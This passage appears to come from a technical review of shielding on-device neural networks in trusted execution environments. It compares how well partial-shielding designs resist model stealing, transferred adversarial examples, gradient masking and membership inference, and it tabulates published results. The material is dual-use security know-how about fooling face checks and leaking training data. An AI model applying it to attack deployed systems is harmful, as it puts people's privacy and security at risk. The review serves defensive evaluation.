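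Zhang and colleagues come close to meeting those conditions. They used one method throughout, limited the change to 0.03 per pixel value, and ran the same test with the whole network shielded. They made the copies as in their accuracy tests, without recorded activations. The table averages the published results for 20 victims (five architectures on four datasets). It leaves out Serdab because of the apparent copying error in its figures.

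| Design | Fidelity | Transferability | Lowest and highest transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shielded (baseline) | 23.9% | 15.4% | 4.2% to 27.5% |
| TEESlice | 29.6% | 12.0% | 1.5% to 26.7% |
| Magnitude | 76.8% | 88.3% | 6.3% to 100% |
| SOTER | 82.4% | 97.3% | 58.5% to 100% |
| ShadowNet | 92.5% | 98.2% | 64.1% to 100% |
| DarkneTZ | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.2% to 100% |
| Nothing shielded | 98.0% | 99.9% | 98.8% to 100% |

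With DarkneTZ, which shields only the last layer, the attacker does practically as well as with no protection. The best evidence that preparing adversarial examples doesn't require an accurate copy comes from AlexNet on CIFAR-100. The copy had 41.6% accuracy, against 56.6% for the unprotected network, and agreed with the victim on only 52.5% of test images. Yet 95.2% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the victim, compared with 24.9% for the baseline. As a share of the possible gain over the baseline, the copy achieved about 67% for accuracy and 95% for transferability. The likely reason is that the copy has the victim's exact early layers. A change that badly distorts their output will cause almost any last layer to misclassify the image, including the hidden one.

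The Magnitude average includes two failures, both on ResNet34. Transferability was 6.3% with CIFAR-10 and 8.9% with the set of faces, about the same as the baseline, and accuracy was also near the baseline. Transferability was above 80% in the other 18 cases.

The baseline's weakness matters here too, because an attacker who trained a decent model on public pictures of the same objects might do better than the baseline without stealing anything. However, the baseline copies start from the same public network as the victim, which probably helps them. Neither effect is likely to explain the difference between 15% and 99%, but they make it hard to tell how much of the 15% comes from access to the victim.

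A low success rate also gives less protection when the attacker owns the device, because the attacker can test altered photographs on the victim and keep only those that fool it. At 15%, about one attempt in seven succeeds, which is enough for someone who needs a single photograph to get past a face check. Even a fully shielded network therefore has to be robust to adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples transfer even better from a nearly exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues also tested copies they had made by recovering weights directly. Transferability was 100% at every size, even for the largest copy, which disagreed with its victim on 0.69% of ordinary test images. They gave no score for an unrelated model as a comparison, but the results fit the expectation that an equivalent or nearly equivalent copy is enough for preparing adversarial examples.

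### Hiding the gradient

If the attack depends on the gradient, a developer might shield layers the gradient has to pass through. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) proposes this for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each holds a copy. A dishonest participant could use its copy to prepare images that fool the other copies. The paper's defence, Pelta, keeps the first few steps of the network in the TEE, so the attacker can compute the gradient back only as far as the edge of the shielded part.

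The Pelta experiments measured how many of 1,000 correctly classified images a network still classified correctly after an attack. Under the many-step method, a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, scored 1.2% on CIFAR-10 without the shield and 99.2% with it, although Pelta shields only 1.34% of that network. Convolutional networks did worse. Under the most sophisticated of the five attacks, a shielded ResNet-56 still classified 57.1% of the images correctly.

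These numbers measure how hard it is to find adversarial examples, not how many exist. The shielded network computes the same function as the unshielded one, so any image that fools one fools the other. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) says such defences give a false sense of robustness, because attacks that don't use gradients often still work. One of its warning signs is that a network resists direct attack better than examples made on a similar substitute.

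The attacker in the Pelta tests had no such substitute and used a random guess for the hidden layers' share of the gradient. Queyrut and colleagues accept that someone could train an approximation of the hidden layers, which is what a replacement block is, and attack through that. They expect this to be difficult, and more so as the developer hides more. But the part they hide in a vision transformer is a linear step followed by the addition of some constants, and if the attacker can read the vector that leaves it, that is the easiest kind of block to determine from recordings. The 99.2% therefore holds for an attacker who hasn't tried to train a replacement.

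The same experiments suggest that a baseline depends heavily on the choice of public model. One attack targets a transformer and a convolutional network at the same time. When Pelta shielded only the transformer, the altered CIFAR-10 images fooled the convolutional network 99.7% of the time and the transformer 0.8% of the time. When it shielded only the convolutional network, the images fooled the transformer 85.9% of the time and the convolutional network 21.1% of the time. On ImageNet, with a larger convolutional network, the images fooled the shielded convolutional network 54.5% of the time. This isn't a clean test of transfer, because the attack also included a meaningless contribution from the shielded model, but a public model baseline could evidently be near zero or above 50%.

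More recent work on shielding doesn't settle the question. Sun and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, judge stolen copies by their accuracy, which can badly understate the danger of adversarial examples, as the AlexNet copy shows. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by running whole vision transformers inside TrustZone, arguing that leaving the TEE at any stage gives an attacker something extra to exploit. To save time, they replace each large weight matrix with two thin ones. If Zhang and colleagues' baseline is a fair guide, running the whole network in the TEE would reduce transferability to between 4% and 27%. Reducing it further would require making the network itself harder to fool.

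### Membership inference

A copy can also help with membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. If a network was trained on a hospital's scans, this could reveal that someone was a patient there. Networks are usually more confident about inputs they were trained on, so the attacker uses confidence as evidence of membership. The copy therefore has to match the victim's confidence, and according to Jagielski and colleagues it has to do so on natural inputs, including any outliers.

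Altered images are irrelevant here. Outliers matter because the attacker asks about one particular record, which may be unusual, and recordings of ordinary use contain few records like it. In the four-layer example, the owner doesn't need a copy for this because the victim's own scores are visible.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the victim returns only labels, so their attacker has to get confidence scores from the copy. Half of the records they tested were in the victim's training data, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The table gives averages for the 12 model-dataset pairs in their main results. The last two columns show what share of the possible gain over the baseline the attacker achieved in membership inference and in task accuracy.

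| Design | Correct membership guesses | Gain, membership | Gain, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shielded, or TEESlice | 50.0% | 0% | 0% and 8% |
| SOTER | 58.0% | 41% | 82% |
| Magnitude | 62.3% | 63% | 86% |
| DarkneTZ | 63.9% | 71% | 90% |
| Serdab | 67.0% | 87% | 91% |
| ShadowNet | 69.8% | 101% | 90% |
| Nothing shielded | 69.6% | 100% | 100% |

The five partial designs differ by at most nine points on task accuracy but by as much as 60 on membership inference. SOTER looks almost as weak as the others at preventing a rival product, but clearly better at protecting the privacy of the training data.

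One of SOTER's results shows how much the attack depends on confidence. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the attacker guessed membership correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% when nothing was shielded. The copy had plainly picked up some information about which images the victim was trained on, since its accuracy was 41 points higher on those images than on others. But the attack used only confidence, which differed by an average of only 6 points. An attacker who knew the correct labels could have guessed "member" whenever the copy was right, and the 41-point gap means those guesses would have been correct about 71% of the time overall.
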